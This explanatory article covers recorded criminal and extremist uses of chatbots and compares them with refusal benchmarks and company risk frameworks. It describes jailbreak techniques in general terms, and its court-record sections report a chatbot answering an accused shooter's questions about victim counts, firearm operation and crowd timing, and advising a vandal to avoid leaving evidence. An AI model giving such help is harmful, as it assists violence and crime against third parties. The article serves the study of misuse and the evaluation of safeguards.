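# Recorded criminal and extremist uses of chatbots, and how they compare with safety tests

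## What counts as chatbot misuse, and where the evidence comes from

Chatbot misuse is a person's use of a chatbot, or of another program that runs on a language model, to commit, prepare or encourage a crime or an act of violence. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude answer messages in ordinary language. They run on large language models, which are trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text. A model that can draft a cover letter can also draft a phishing email. Known cases of misuse include fraud, extortion, hacking and a small number of stabbings, bombings and shootings. Outsiders learn about them from court files, interviews, reports by AI companies, crime complaints, incident databases and laboratory tests.

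In chatbot misuse, the harmful aim comes from the user, and the model may do exactly what the user asked. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this point when it separates misuse from AI behaviour that departs from what users intended. Making a model more obedient therefore doesn't prevent misuse. Developers have to make it sometimes refuse some users, usually without knowing who they are.

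### Guardrails, jailbreaks and open weights

Guardrails are the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. Developers train a model to decline, say, a request for help with a bomb, and many add separate programs that scan the user's message and the model's answer. A jailbreak is a way of wording or arranging requests so that the model answers what it would otherwise refuse. Users can sometimes do this by rephrasing a request or splitting it into small, harmless-looking steps, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), a scientific survey that drew on more than 100 experts. One crowd-sourced project collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Many of the best models now resist most known jailbreaks, but people keep finding new ones.

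Guardrails do much less against a person who runs an open-weight model. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine a model's answers. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can download the model, run it on a private machine and remove the guardrails. Those conversations never reach the developer's servers.

### What the model adds, and for whom

A chatbot can answer a request without the answer making any difference. Uplift is what the model adds beyond what the same person could have done with other available means. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) lists public documents, search engines and ordinary software as the means to compare it with. The choice of comparison matters a lot. A would-be arsonist without a chatbot still has a search engine, a library and perhaps a knowledgeable friend. Almost any correct answer counts as uplift when compared with having no help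 at all, but many would not count when compared with using a search engine.

The direct way to measure uplift is to have some people attempt a task with a model and others with, for instance, the internet alone. Few such experiments exist for harmful tasks, and *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* faults existing studies, including ones by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, for small samples, missing control conditions and methods too different to compare. A criminal case has no control group, so someone has to judge what the offender would have found without the chatbot.

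A threat model is a stated assumption about who will misuse a system, how skilled they are, how they will do it and what harm will result. Under the U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guidelines, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), developers should write down the actor, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, how the model's abilities are relevant to each task, and the harm itself. The chain matters because a model may help with only some of the tasks, and a plot can still fail for lack of materials, equipment or a way to deliver the harm. One ability can also require several threat models. The guidelines' example is automated search for software flaws, which a criminal organisation and a state might use in different ways.

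Skill at crime is separate from skill with AI. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) grades people on AI skill, so an experienced bomb-maker who types questions into ChatGPT would rank near the bottom. A "basic" actor uses prompts to steer a model through an existing interface. An "advanced" actor connects the model to other tools and sets up long automatic workflows, and the top of the scale includes people who alter a model's weights.

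*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) splits the risk a model adds into four quantities: how many people attack, how often they try, how likely each attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. The paper estimated these for nine kinds of cyberattack. In its estimates, AI raised the total risk in seven, and no single quantity accounted for most of the rise. The paper advises against relying on the exact numbers. The split is still useful, because a test of an email's quality would miss what a fraudster gains by sending the same clumsy email to ten times as many people.

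### Five roles a chatbot can play

To read that an offender "used AI" is to learn very little. It helps to ask what the chatbot was doing in the case.

- Substitute for a search engine: the person asks for a fact and gets it. Legal experts told CNN, in a story carried by ABC 17 News, that the law treats chat logs much as it treats Google searches, such as those that prosecutors showed the jury in the murder trial of Brian Walshe.
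- Planning aid: the person describes a goal, and the model supplies steps, code or corrections fitted to it. Police in Sydney allege that a chatbot helped a man write code and gave him "coaching" for a breach of court data, according to Information Age's *Sydney man allegedly used ChatGPT in court data breach* (2026). That is an allegation, not a court's finding.
- Producer of text or images: the model makes the scam message, the fake photograph or the propaganda. The Islamic State's Khorasan branch used AI-generated news bulletins to claim attacks in 2024, as Wells (2025), in *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, recounts.
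- Confidant that encourages: the person talks about a grievance or a plan and the replies approve of it. The earliest well-known example is the 2021 Windsor Castle case, in which a young man with a crossbow set out to kill Queen Elizabeth II after weeks of conversation with a companion chatbot.
- Agent that carries out steps: the model acts through software tools, with little or no supervision. Where a planning aid would tell a hacker which command to type, an agent types it.

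A single case can involve more than one kind of misuse. Wells writes that the 16-year-old who carried out a school stabbing in Pirkkala, Finland, in May 2025 used AI both to draft a manifesto and to prepare the attack.

The right comparison also depends on the chatbot's role. If it answers a factual question, the alternative is a search engine. If it makes a fake document, the alternative is a forger or a few evenings' work. If it serves as a confidant, the alternative is a friend or an online forum. The usual idea of uplift fits this last role badly, because the person may learn nothing new and still come away more determined. Allen (2025), in *Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?*, therefore treats radicalisation by conversation as a separate problem from attack planning and propaganda.

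### Questions to put to a case

Five questions get most of what there is to get out of a case:

- What did the person ask, and was it before, during or after the crime?
- Did the model comply?
- Did the person need a jailbreak?
- What did the answer add to what the person could have found elsewhere?
- What happened in the end?

A small vandalism case from Missouri is a useful example because the police record includes the chatbot's replies. In August 2025 a student damaged 17 cars in a campus parking lot. At about 3:47 that morning he asked ChatGPT how much trouble he was in and whether anyone could know it was him, according to the police report described in *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026). The model complied, and its replies included advice to stay quiet and avoid leaving evidence, according to the transcript reported in *'Don't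 Admit Anything'* (Tech Times UK, 2026). The messages the newspapers quote are plain questions in slang, with no sign of a jailbreak.

The chatbot's answer added almost nothing, because most people already know to stay quiet when the police question them. The student did not stay quiet anyway. He let officers search his phone, and they arrested him based on the chat. He pleaded guilty to felony property damage, and a judge gave him five years' probation. The conversation also took place after the damage, so the chatbot had no part in the crime itself. Even so, a count of "crimes involving ChatGPT" might well include the case.

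Other chat logs that reach court contain no misuse. Waldvogel and De Vynck, reporting for the Washington Post, found 12 court cases in two years that cited chatbot logs. In one, a teenager sued social media companies, whose lawyers put his private chats into the record. In another, a financial executive had asked Claude about defence strategies after learning he was under investigation for fraud. In Italy, a stalking victim had asked ChatGPT for advice before her stalker murdered her. The OECD's *ChatGPT Conversations Used as Evidence in Aurora Tila Stalking and Murder Case* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, is labelled an "AI incident", although according to a note on the same page, the chatbot did not contribute to the harm and the event does not qualify.

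### How a case becomes known

Cases drop out at every step before the public can read about them. Someone has to use a model, the use has to leave a log, an investigator or a company has to look at the log, and somebody has to publish what was in it.

ChatGPT logs stay in a user's account until the user deletes them, and OpenAI erases deleted and temporary chats after 30 days, according to the retention policy quoted in Tom's Guide's *20 million ChatGPT logs are to be shown in court*. An agency that acts before the data is erased can ask a company to keep it while the agency seeks a warrant, and Anthropic cites a US law that allows such a request for 90 days. People who delete their chats early, or who run an open-weight model at home, leave much less evidence, so the known cases probably over-represent careless users.

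Police can get chat records from a person's phone or from the chatbot company. Often they just ask to see the phone, and Michael Price of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers told Waldvogel and De Vynck that most people consent. Under OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026), the company gives governments user data only in response to valid legal process or in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. The company route is new. Winston & Strawn's *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence* (2025) describes a warrant from a federal court in Maine as the first known federal warrant to ask OpenAI for user data, and quotes Diggs, a former US attorney, as expecting "a lot more".

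Governments sent OpenAI 13 requests for the content of conversations in the second half of 2024, according to OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data*. The figure was 75 in OpenAI's report for the second half of 2025, and 146 for the first half of 2026 on its *Trust & transparency* page. Some of the increase comes from growth in users. But in roughly the first year of that period, ChatGPT's weekly users grew 3.5-fold, from 200 million to 700 million according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, while content requests grew almost sixfold. Investigators therefore seem to be seeking conversations more often per user. The measure is rough because the requests cover every kind of investigation and exclude conversations that police found by searching phones with consent.

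Companies also look for misuse themselves. OpenAI uses software to scan conversations, passes worrying ones to human reviewers, and reports a user to the police if a reviewer sees an imminent and credible risk to others. It declined to tell the Post how often it had reported users.

Evidence that police collect may still never become public, because they need not present all of it in court. The Post's 12 cases are therefore a minimum. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that people and institutions often hesitate to report AI-enabled fraud because they are embarrassed or fear further harm.

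Evidence of chatbot misuse comes from several sources, each with different limits. Court records show chatbot use only if police looked for it. Threat reports, in which companies describe accounts they have banned, cover only what the company noticed and chose to publish. Interviews don't require chat logs, but they depend on what people will admit. Victims who file complaints may not know what software the offender used, and incident databases mostly collect what journalists have already reported. Laboratory tests are easy to repeat because they don't need an offender, but they don't show whether real offenders behave like the testers.

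### The same use, four times the cases

An invented example shows how much the number of known cases depends on how often police check chat logs. Suppose a country has 200 violent plots a year, and 20 of them involve a chatbot. Police check the chat logs in some share of the plots, chosen without knowing which ones involved a chatbot, and every case they find becomes public.

| Share of plots in which police examine chat logs | Plots examined | Chatbot cases recorded | Recorded cases as a share of all 200 plots | Recorded cases as a share of plots examined |
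|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 | 4 | 2% | 10% |
| 80% | 160 | 16 | 8% | 10% |

If police move from the first row to the second over a few years, recorded cases rise from 4 to 16. A newspaper could truthfully report that recorded cases had quadrupled, even though use had not changed. Only the last column stays the same, and calculating it requires knowing how many times police looked and found nothing. Neither the Post's count nor OpenAI's totals include that number. Real police also don't choose which cases to check at random. If they start with the chat logs of suspects who have mentioned ChatGPT, even the last column will be too high.

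Even a perfect count would need to be compared with the base rate, which is how common chatbot use is in the population the plotters come from. More than a billion people use AI, so some offenders would use it even if it didn't help them, just as they use phones and maps. If half the people of the plotters' age talked to a chatbot every week, about 100 of the 200 plotters would do so regardless of their plots, and some would mention what was on their minds.

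Wells predicted in September 2025 that AI would turn up in more terrorism prosecutions for much the same reason. He thought none of the cases public at the time showed a capability that the attacker would have struggled to get by other means. By December, Allen had listed attacks or foiled plots in Singapore, Finland, Las Vegas and Palm Springs in which the planner had consulted AI. The list of cases had grown, but judging whether Wells was right about uplift would require comparing plots that used a chatbot with similar plots that did not.

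## What safety benchmarks and company risk frameworks assume about misusers

Developers test a model before anyone has committed a crime with it, so they have to guess what a misuser will be like. Both benchmarks and company risk frameworks contain such guesses. A benchmark is a fixed set of requests or tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models, and most misuse benchmarks test whether a model refuses. A risk framework is a published policy in which a company names the dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. The frameworks start from what a model could do for someone if it didn't refuse.

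### How a refusal benchmark works

The tester starts with a list of harmful requests, usually a few hundred, in categories such as weapons, fraud and harassment. A script sends each request to the model and saves the answer. An automatic grader, often a second language model, then marks each answer as harmful or not. The main result is usually the attack success rate, the number of harmful answers divided by the number of requests. A model that gives harmful answers to 12 out of 400 requests has a rate of 3%. To test a jailbreak, researchers run the same list with the jailbreak applied and measure how much the rate rises.

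A lot of the early work on safety benchmarks went into improving how answers were graded. AdvBench (Zou and colleagues, 2023) has about 500 short instructions to do or explain something harmful. Researchers often scored the answers by searching for stock refusal phrases, so a nonsensical reply could count as a successful attack. HarmBench (Mazeika and colleagues, 2024) has 510 requests and a language model trained to grade the answers, so that people testing different jailbreaks would score them the same way. StrongREJECT (Souly and colleagues, 2024) also grades how specific and convincing each answer is. Souly and colleagues found that some jailbreaks stop a model from refusing but make its answers worse, and that older graders had counted many of those answers as full successes.

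AgentHarm (Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) gives a model simulated tools and 110 harmful tasks that take several steps. To get a high harm score, the model must comply and complete the tasks competently. WMDP (Li and colleagues, 2024) tests knowledge rather than refusal. Its 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security serve as a stand-in for knowledge that would help someone build a weapon or attack a network. A model scores high by answering correctly, even if it would refuse to give a user the same information.

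AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, is more like a consumer safety rating. It covers 12 categories of hazard, from violent crime to unreliable specialist advice, and grades a system from Poor to Excellent by comparing it with reference models. MLCommons keeps the official prompts secret so that developers can't train on them. For a 2024 trial version, MLCommons also said it had typical, malicious and vulnerable users in mind.

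### What OpenAI reports in 2026

When developers release a model, they publish a system card, a document on its safety. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports the company's own tests in its chapters on harmful requests and jailbreaks, and none of these six benchmarks. OpenAI says that its older standard tests had become "relatively saturated", meaning that recent models passed nearly all of them, and that it built harder ones around conversations its models had been handling badly. It points out that the scores therefore don't show how often the model fails in ordinary use.

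Some of the new tests no longer rely on a single revealing request. In one set, on violence and self-harm, the model typically has to infer the user's intent from the whole conversation. Another set covers models acting through software tools, and OpenAI says Astra behaves more safely than its predecessor when people ask it to help plan a violent attack or commit fraud.

For jailbreaks, OpenAI ran a fixed list of attack prompts on biology, violence and hacking. It also ran a test in which an automated attacker reads each answer and changes its approach over several turns. The model passes only if it resists all *n* attempts, which is a much harder standard than an average. If a model has an attack success rate of 1% and the attempts are independent, its chance of resisting 100 attempts is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so a patient person would probably get what they wanted from it.

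These tests are closer to how people use chatbots than AdvBench is, but outsiders can't rerun them because they are built from private conversations. OpenAI also warns that scores from its earlier cards are generally not comparable with newer scores, because the tests and graders keep changing. Readers therefore have to rely on the company's own account of how results have changed over time.

### The person behind "how do I build a bomb?"

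The usual example of a benchmark request is "how do I build a bomb?" The model is given no information about the sender and no history, so it can judge the request only by its wording. A refusal benchmark made of such questions makes four assumptions about the person asking.

Safety benchmarks assume that a misuser will openly name the harmful thing, so a model can pass by recognising the topic. Asking about one ingredient at a time, or giving an innocent reason, would test the model differently.

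The assumed misusers ask once and, if refused, don't rephrase, come back the next day or try another company's chatbot. They also haven't spent the previous month talking to the model about the people they hate.

Safety benchmarks and company risk frameworks assume that misusers are kept from committing a crime by a lack of information, so a chatbot's refusal to provide it would prevent the crime. This assumption is wrong if the person can easily find the same instructions elsewhere or can't get the materials.

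Finally, safety benchmarks assume that an answer is harmful whoever reads it. The grader scores only the text, so an answer gets the same score whether the reader is a novelist or a bomber.

These assumptions fit someone who uses a chatbot as a search engine, but they fit poorly when someone confides in it. In the Windsor Castle case, a grader looking for dangerous information could have passed every reply from the companion chatbot. The Missouri student wouldn't match the list either, because he asked his questions after the event.

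The bomb question is still worth asking because it's easy to run, and a model that gives bomb instructions to anyone who asks plainly has an obvious fault. But a 99% refusal rate doesn't mean a 99% reduction in bombings. Some newer benchmarks take their requests from real cases, which tests the assumptions about misusers more directly.

### Problems with benchmarks as measuring instruments

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 AI safety benchmarks and compares them with how safety engineers measure risk in other fields. It records which risks each benchmark covers, how the benchmark turns results into a number and how it connects that number to real-world harm.

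The "Rumsfeld matrix", a grid from risk management, sorts risks by whether people are aware of them and whether they understand them. Under this scheme, 170 of the 210 benchmarks (81%) used fixed prompts to test for known risks. Another 33 searched for new forms of risks that people already anticipate. Only five tested for problems that other research fields had documented but safety testers had mostly ignored, and two looked for wholly unforeseen behaviour. Only 72 benchmarks came with a clear statement of what they left out.

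Scoring was just as uniform, with 166 of the 210 benchmarks using the share of answers that passed or failed as their main or only measure. A plain pass rate is a poor measure of how likely a failure is or how bad it would be, both of which an engineer would want to know. For example, it can count a rude joke and a recipe for nerve gas as one failure each. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished between levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels.

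Yu and colleagues also propose a correction for how often people ask for each kind of thing:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real messages that make such a request

One example applies the formula to Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, using the share of real messages in each category from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The model refused similar shares of test requests about self-harm (97.8%) and hate (95.1%), but hate requests made up 0.14% of real messages, against 0.05% for self-harm. By the formula, the model would give a bad answer on self-harm about once in 90,000 messages, and on hate about once in 15,000.

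The correction is an improvement, but it still assumes that real users word their requests like the benchmark's prompts and are no more persistent than the test allows for. It also ignores severity. A sample of ordinary conversations might contain no examples of the rarest and worst crimes, and the formula would then give them a risk of zero.

Many of the 210 benchmarks in the review test for things like biased or toxic language, so its percentages don't describe misuse benchmarks in particular. They also give an obscure benchmark the same weight as HarmBench. The most relevant criticism of the benchmarks, that a refusal rate is a proxy for harm, doesn't depend on these percentages. As the paper points out, halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm done.

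### The three risk frameworks

The companies' risk frameworks describe misusers who are more ambitious than the one who asks about a bomb. They may have a science degree, and some have funding.

The frameworks change often, so the version matters. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the second version, from April 2025. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced in August that the company would "evolve" the document. This came after one of its models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and after early evidence that Astra had reached the top threshold for hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes the change as a rewrite of a text that mostly dates from 2023. OpenAI still used the existing thresholds for Astra in September, and no replacement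 appears to have come out by early December. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, in effect since July 8, 2026. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which governs Google DeepMind's models, is at version 3.1, from April.

| Framework | Misuse with a threshold | Misuser described | Size of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity | A novice, for the lower biological threshold | Severe: thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
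| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree; for novel weapons, a well-funded team | Catastrophic; for novel weapons, comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Google, version 3.1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN); cyber; manipulation | "Low to medium resourced actors" for CBRN; nobody in particular for the others | Severe; a lower CBRN level covers "significant" harm |

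All three companies also have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic and Google have others for models that might act against their developers' wishes. Those thresholds mostly cover risks other than misuse.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two capability thresholds that require safeguards. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability could open up new routes to severe harm, and needs safeguards during development too. For biology, High means that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. The system card *ChatGPT agent* describes a model that OpenAI treated as High as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it met this definition.

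Anthropic gives the fullest description of potential misusers. For known weapons, it describes individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds. The misusers it describes for novel weapons are a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, which could use the model in place of one of a few hundred leading specialists. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could help moderately resourced state programmes, according to the version log in Anthropic (2026).

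The companies also compare their models with different alternatives. For novel weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Google measures how much a model helps beyond what a person could manage without any generative AI. It considers rival models later, when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If another company's public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that releasing its own adds little risk. So a model can give enough help, compared with no AI, to cross Google's threshold and still be acceptable to release, partly because that help is already available elsewhere.

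None of the three frameworks has a threshold for conventional explosives, guns, knives, arson or ordinary scams, even though bomb instructions are the most familiar request in refusal testing. A person who got bomb instructions from a chatbot for a terrorist attack would be breaking all three companies' usage policies, but the model that supplied them wouldn't have crossed a threshold in any framework.

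### Why severity and irreversibility decide the list

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the danger it poses is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible.

A stabbing that someone planned with a chatbot is plausible, since it has happened, and a victim's death is irreversible. But it fails on severity, because the framework counts victims in thousands, and probably on novelty too. Fraud is harder to judge. Many small scams could add up to a very large sum, but this would take months or years, and a company can spot the pattern and close accounts along the way, so it would be difficult to call the damage immediate or irreversible.

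This also explains the last criterion. Safeguards at these thresholds are expensive and can delay a release. If a harm builds up slowly, a company can release the model, watch what people do and fix the filters. With an engineered disease, the first failure might cause a catastrophe before the company can fix anything. The argument that rare catastrophes deserve priority depends heavily on how real that danger is.

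A harm must meet other criteria besides severity to get onto OpenAI's list. Nuclear and radiological weapons could do severe harm, but OpenAI put them in a separate group, "Research Categories", for harms that didn't yet meet the criteria. It removed persuasion from the framework and dealt with it through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political use and investigations of misuse.

Google's framework does more to cover lesser harms. The "significant" level for CBRN, new in version 3.1, covers attacks that fall short of severe. Google also says it will consider how often people have attempted misuse, and how serious it was, when judging whether its safeguards are strong enough. Real cases can therefore affect that decision, although mainly within the kinds of harm Google has chosen to track.

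### Terrorism as a missing category

The obvious objection is that the worst threat may not be the most likely one. *Overlooking the obvious* (2026), an opinion article in Breaking Defense, warns that the US government and AI companies risk confusing the two in their thinking about terrorism. *Closing the Gap* (Heath, 2026) makes a more detailed case by comparing the three frameworks, and finds that none treats terrorism and violent extremism as a distinct risk area. OpenAI's comes closest, mentioning terrorists as possible users of chemical, biological and similar weapons.

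Heath says governments have mostly done the same. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists weapons of that kind, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation as systemic risks, but not terrorism. The UK's AI Security Institute tests for criminal misuse without naming terrorism. A bill in the US Congress would require yearly assessments of terrorists' use of AI but put no duties on developers. Heath also counts only two public test exercises focused on terrorism before July 2026; both were academic and neither was repeated. That month, the organisation Tech Against Terrorism announced a benchmark for terrorism.

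Heath runs an AI safety company that works with the results of adversarial testing, and he does such testing as a consultant for OpenAI and Anthropic. He knows the field from the inside, but he also stands to gain from more of the testing he recommends. His interest doesn't affect the main finding, which anyone can check against the documents.

The developers would probably reply that they deal with terrorism outside their risk frameworks. Anthropic says in its policy that it also considers non-catastrophic risks important, and that its Usage Policy and its research on social effects address other concerns. Heath reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all prohibit terrorist uses. OpenAI listed extremism among the disallowed content it tested for in GPT-5.5, and Anthropic included an extremism scenario when it tested its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. He found no similar language in the card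 for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. OpenAI's tests for hidden violent intent in Astra, published two weeks after his article, strengthen the reply. The companies also ban accounts, which they can do regardless of what their frameworks contain.

The reply is fair on coverage but weaker on commitment, because a usage policy binds the user, while a threshold binds the company as far as a voluntary policy can. The frameworks don't require a developer to hold back a model that does badly on an extremism test. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic defines extremism in the cards Heath examined, so an outsider can't tell what the models passed.

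Still, it isn't clear that a new category would help. The frameworks sort risks by what a model can do, whereas terrorism is a motive. A terrorist who wants a biological weapon already falls under the existing thresholds. One who plans a knife attack and wants encouragement needs nothing that only an advanced model could provide, so it's hard to say what ability a terrorism threshold would measure. Heath doesn't propose one. He asks for regular tests by terrorism specialists, a channel for companies and governments to share signs of misuse, and permanent staff in public bodies to work on the subject. The companies could do their part without changing their frameworks.

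## Court records of individual attackers and plotters

The most detailed accounts of what individual attackers asked a chatbot come from legal documents. Investigators and lawyers write these documents to get an arrest, a conviction or damages, so they quote only the parts of a conversation that help their case.

| Document | Who writes it, and why | What it usually shows of a chat |
|---|---|---|
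| Criminal complaint with affidavit | An investigator, to show a judge that there is probable cause | A few of the suspect's questions |
| Indictment | Prosecutors, with a grand jury's approval, to set out the charges | Little or nothing |
| Exhibits | Either side, to prove its case in court | Selected messages, sometimes with the answers |
| Civil complaint against an AI company | Victims or their families, to win damages | The chatbot's worst answers |
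| Motion to dismiss | The company, to end the suit early | Mostly legal argument, sometimes the chatbot's warnings |

### Why the questions are often public and the answers aren't

A suspect's questions to a chatbot can help prosecutors prove what he did and what he intended. The chatbot's answers reveal less about him, so investigators often summarise them or leave them out.

In 2026, Florida prosecutors charged Hisham Abugharbieh with two murders. According to ABC 17 News, their affidavit quotes questions he allegedly asked ChatGPT about disposing of a body. It only summarizes ChatGPT's answer, which was that the idea sounded dangerous. Abugharbieh then allegedly asked how anyone would find out. The summary doesn't show whether ChatGPT refused or gave a warning and then answered anyway.

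The Palisades fire case in Los Angeles is similar. A jury convicted Jonathan Rinderknecht in November 2026, after an earlier jury had split 10–2, according to IBTimes UK's *Man Who Asked ChatGPT About Cigarette Fire Liability Convicted in Palisades Fire* (2026). He had asked ChatGPT whether a person is at fault if their cigarette starts a fire. According to the investigator's affidavit, ChatGPT answered "yes" and gave an explanation, which the affidavit does not describe. Prosecutors thought he was preparing an innocent explanation for the fire. He asked after the fire had started, so ChatGPT's answer did not help him start it.

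The user's question can be the useful part of a chat log in a civil case too. In a Michigan employment dispute described by TechSpot, a tire salesman accused of taking customers to a rival firm had asked ChatGPT whether deleted emails could be recovered.

If an attacker dies, there is usually no trial and so no exhibits. Police also have good reason not to publish chatbot answers that contain working instructions.

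In a lawsuit against an AI company, unlike in a criminal case, the chatbot's conduct is the issue, so the families' lawyers quote its most damaging answers. The company responds with the warnings and hotline referrals from the same log. Someone who read only these civil complaints would probably conclude that chatbots comply with nearly everything, while criminal filings contain a lot about what users ask and very little about whether chatbots comply.

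### Las Vegas, Palm Springs, Singapore and Pirkkala

On January 1, 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a serving US Army Green Beret, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas as its load of fireworks and fuel exploded. Seven other people had minor injuries. Police later published questions he had asked ChatGPT in the days before, about explosives, guns and the law on buying them. The questions were plain, with no sign of a jailbreak. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him publicly available information along with warnings against harmful or illegal activity. OpenAI's account is hard to check because the police published mostly his side of the conversation.

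The Las Vegas sheriff, Kevin McMahill, called Livelsberger's case the first he knew of in the United States in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build a device. The case is weak evidence of uplift, because Livelsberger was a special forces soldier who bought ordinary consumer goods and could have found the same facts with a search engine.

The Palm Springs record is even less detailed. Guy Edward Bartkus died in May 2025 when he set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic, injuring four people. The public information about his chatbot use comes from the complaint against Daniel Park, whom prosecutors accused of sending Bartkus chemicals for explosives. According to the FBI, records from an AI chat application showed that Bartkus had looked for information on making powerful explosions. The complaint didn't name the application or quote its answers. Park died in custody that June, so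 his case never reached trial either. Investigators said that Park had a written recipe for an explosive at home, which suggests that the two men had other sources, and the complaint doesn't show what the chatbot added to them.

Singapore can detain people without trial under its Internal Security Act, so these cases leave no ordinary court record. In 2025 its Internal Security Department described two 17-year-olds it had detained before they could attack anyone. One supported the Islamic State and was planning a knife attack. He had used a chatbot to write a pledge of allegiance and a declaration of armed jihad. The other wanted to attack mosques and had asked a chatbot how to make ammunition. The department gave only short summaries, so it is unclear whether the second teenager got a usable answer. The first clearly got his text, but he could have written a pledge himself or copied one.

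The 16-year-old in Pirkkala, Finland, stabbed three girls at his school, all of whom survived. Wells recounted that he had used AI for both his manifesto and his preparations. A knife attack on classmates takes very little technical knowledge. If the chatbot made a difference, it may have been by keeping him at work on the plan, which a list of his questions wouldn't show.

### The Florida State University shooting

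The shooting at Florida State University (FSU) on April 17, 2025, has by far the fullest public record, including the chatbot's answers. Prosecutors accuse Phoenix Ikner, then a 20-year-old student, of killing Robert Morales and Tiru Chabba and wounding several other people around the student union. Ikner has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors are seeking the death penalty, as Martin reported in *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* (2026).

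There is no verdict yet, as the trial was postponed from October 19, 2026, to June 2027, according to *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay* (Chaney, 2026). The chat logs are already public because the local state attorney's office released them to reporters who requested them.

#### How many messages there are

Published counts of the AI messages in the FSU shooting case differ widely. Court filings show more than 200 in evidence, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026), while The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* gives more than 270. The state attorney's records contain more than 13,000 messages spanning more than a year, News4Jax reported in *Florida attorney general targets OpenAI over ChatGPT's role in FSU campus shooting* (2026). Accounts of the civil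 litigation put the total at 16,000.

The smaller figures cover only the messages that lawyers selected, while the larger ones cover the whole account. The two larger totals may differ because of their date ranges or how replies were counted. Based on these figures, about 2% of the messages went into evidence.

Ikner used ChatGPT almost daily for things like homework, haircuts, weight loss and messages to women he liked, according to a Florida Phoenix report carried by Orlando Weekly. A person reading only the 2% would see a man working towards a shooting, but in the full log the same questions are scattered among thousands of ordinary ones, at least until the last morning.

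#### What he asked, and what ChatGPT answered

In 2024 Ikner asked ChatGPT more than once about Timothy McVeigh, the Oklahoma City bomber, and whether McVeigh had been right. In March 2025 he asked about terrorism and then about the shootings at Columbine and Virginia Tech, according to WKMG ClickOrlando's *FSU shooting suspect used ChatGPT to help plan fatal attack* (2026). He also wrote about loneliness, rejection and suicide. ChatGPT sometimes told him that it couldn't diagnose him, described the symptoms of depression and suggested a counsellor or a crisis line.

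On the morning of the shooting, he asked how the country would react to a shooting at FSU. ChatGPT described a lockdown, heavy news coverage and condolences from the president. At 9:27 he asked how many victims it usually takes to get media attention. ChatGPT gave a number and listed circumstances in which fewer would be enough. About a minute later he asked about that number of victims at FSU, and ChatGPT replied that the national media would almost certainly cover it.

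Over roughly the next two hours, ChatGPT answered his questions about how to operate a shotgun and a Glock handgun, and when the student union was busiest. At 11:54, three minutes before the shooting began, he asked about the shotgun's safety catch and got detailed instructions.

In one of the exchanges about guns, ChatGPT asked what he planned to use the weapon for and added that it could "help recommend the right kind of firearm or ammo". Nothing in the reported exchange suggests that ChatGPT was checking whether he was dangerous.

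The published excerpts show no jailbreak, and he didn't need one. Nearly every one of these questions, asked on its own, could come from a gun owner, a student looking for a quiet lunch or someone frightened of school shootings. ChatGPT could pass on most of them in a test that scores one request at a time. The danger lay in the questions taken together, and ChatGPT had access to all of them, or at least they were all in the same account.

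The log contains a similar failure. In September 2024 Ikner asked whether his online contact with a 15-year-old girl was legal, and ChatGPT told him it wasn't. In March 2025 it helped him word a request for intimate pictures from a girlfriend he described as long-distance. The Florida Phoenix thought ChatGPT had either forgotten the girl's age or assumed the girlfriend was someone else.

#### What the answers added

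OpenAI says ChatGPT "provided factual responses to questions with information that could be found broadly" online and didn't encourage or promote illegal activity. The company told the Florida Phoenix that it learned of the shooting in late April 2025, found an account it believed was Ikner's and passed the information to the police.

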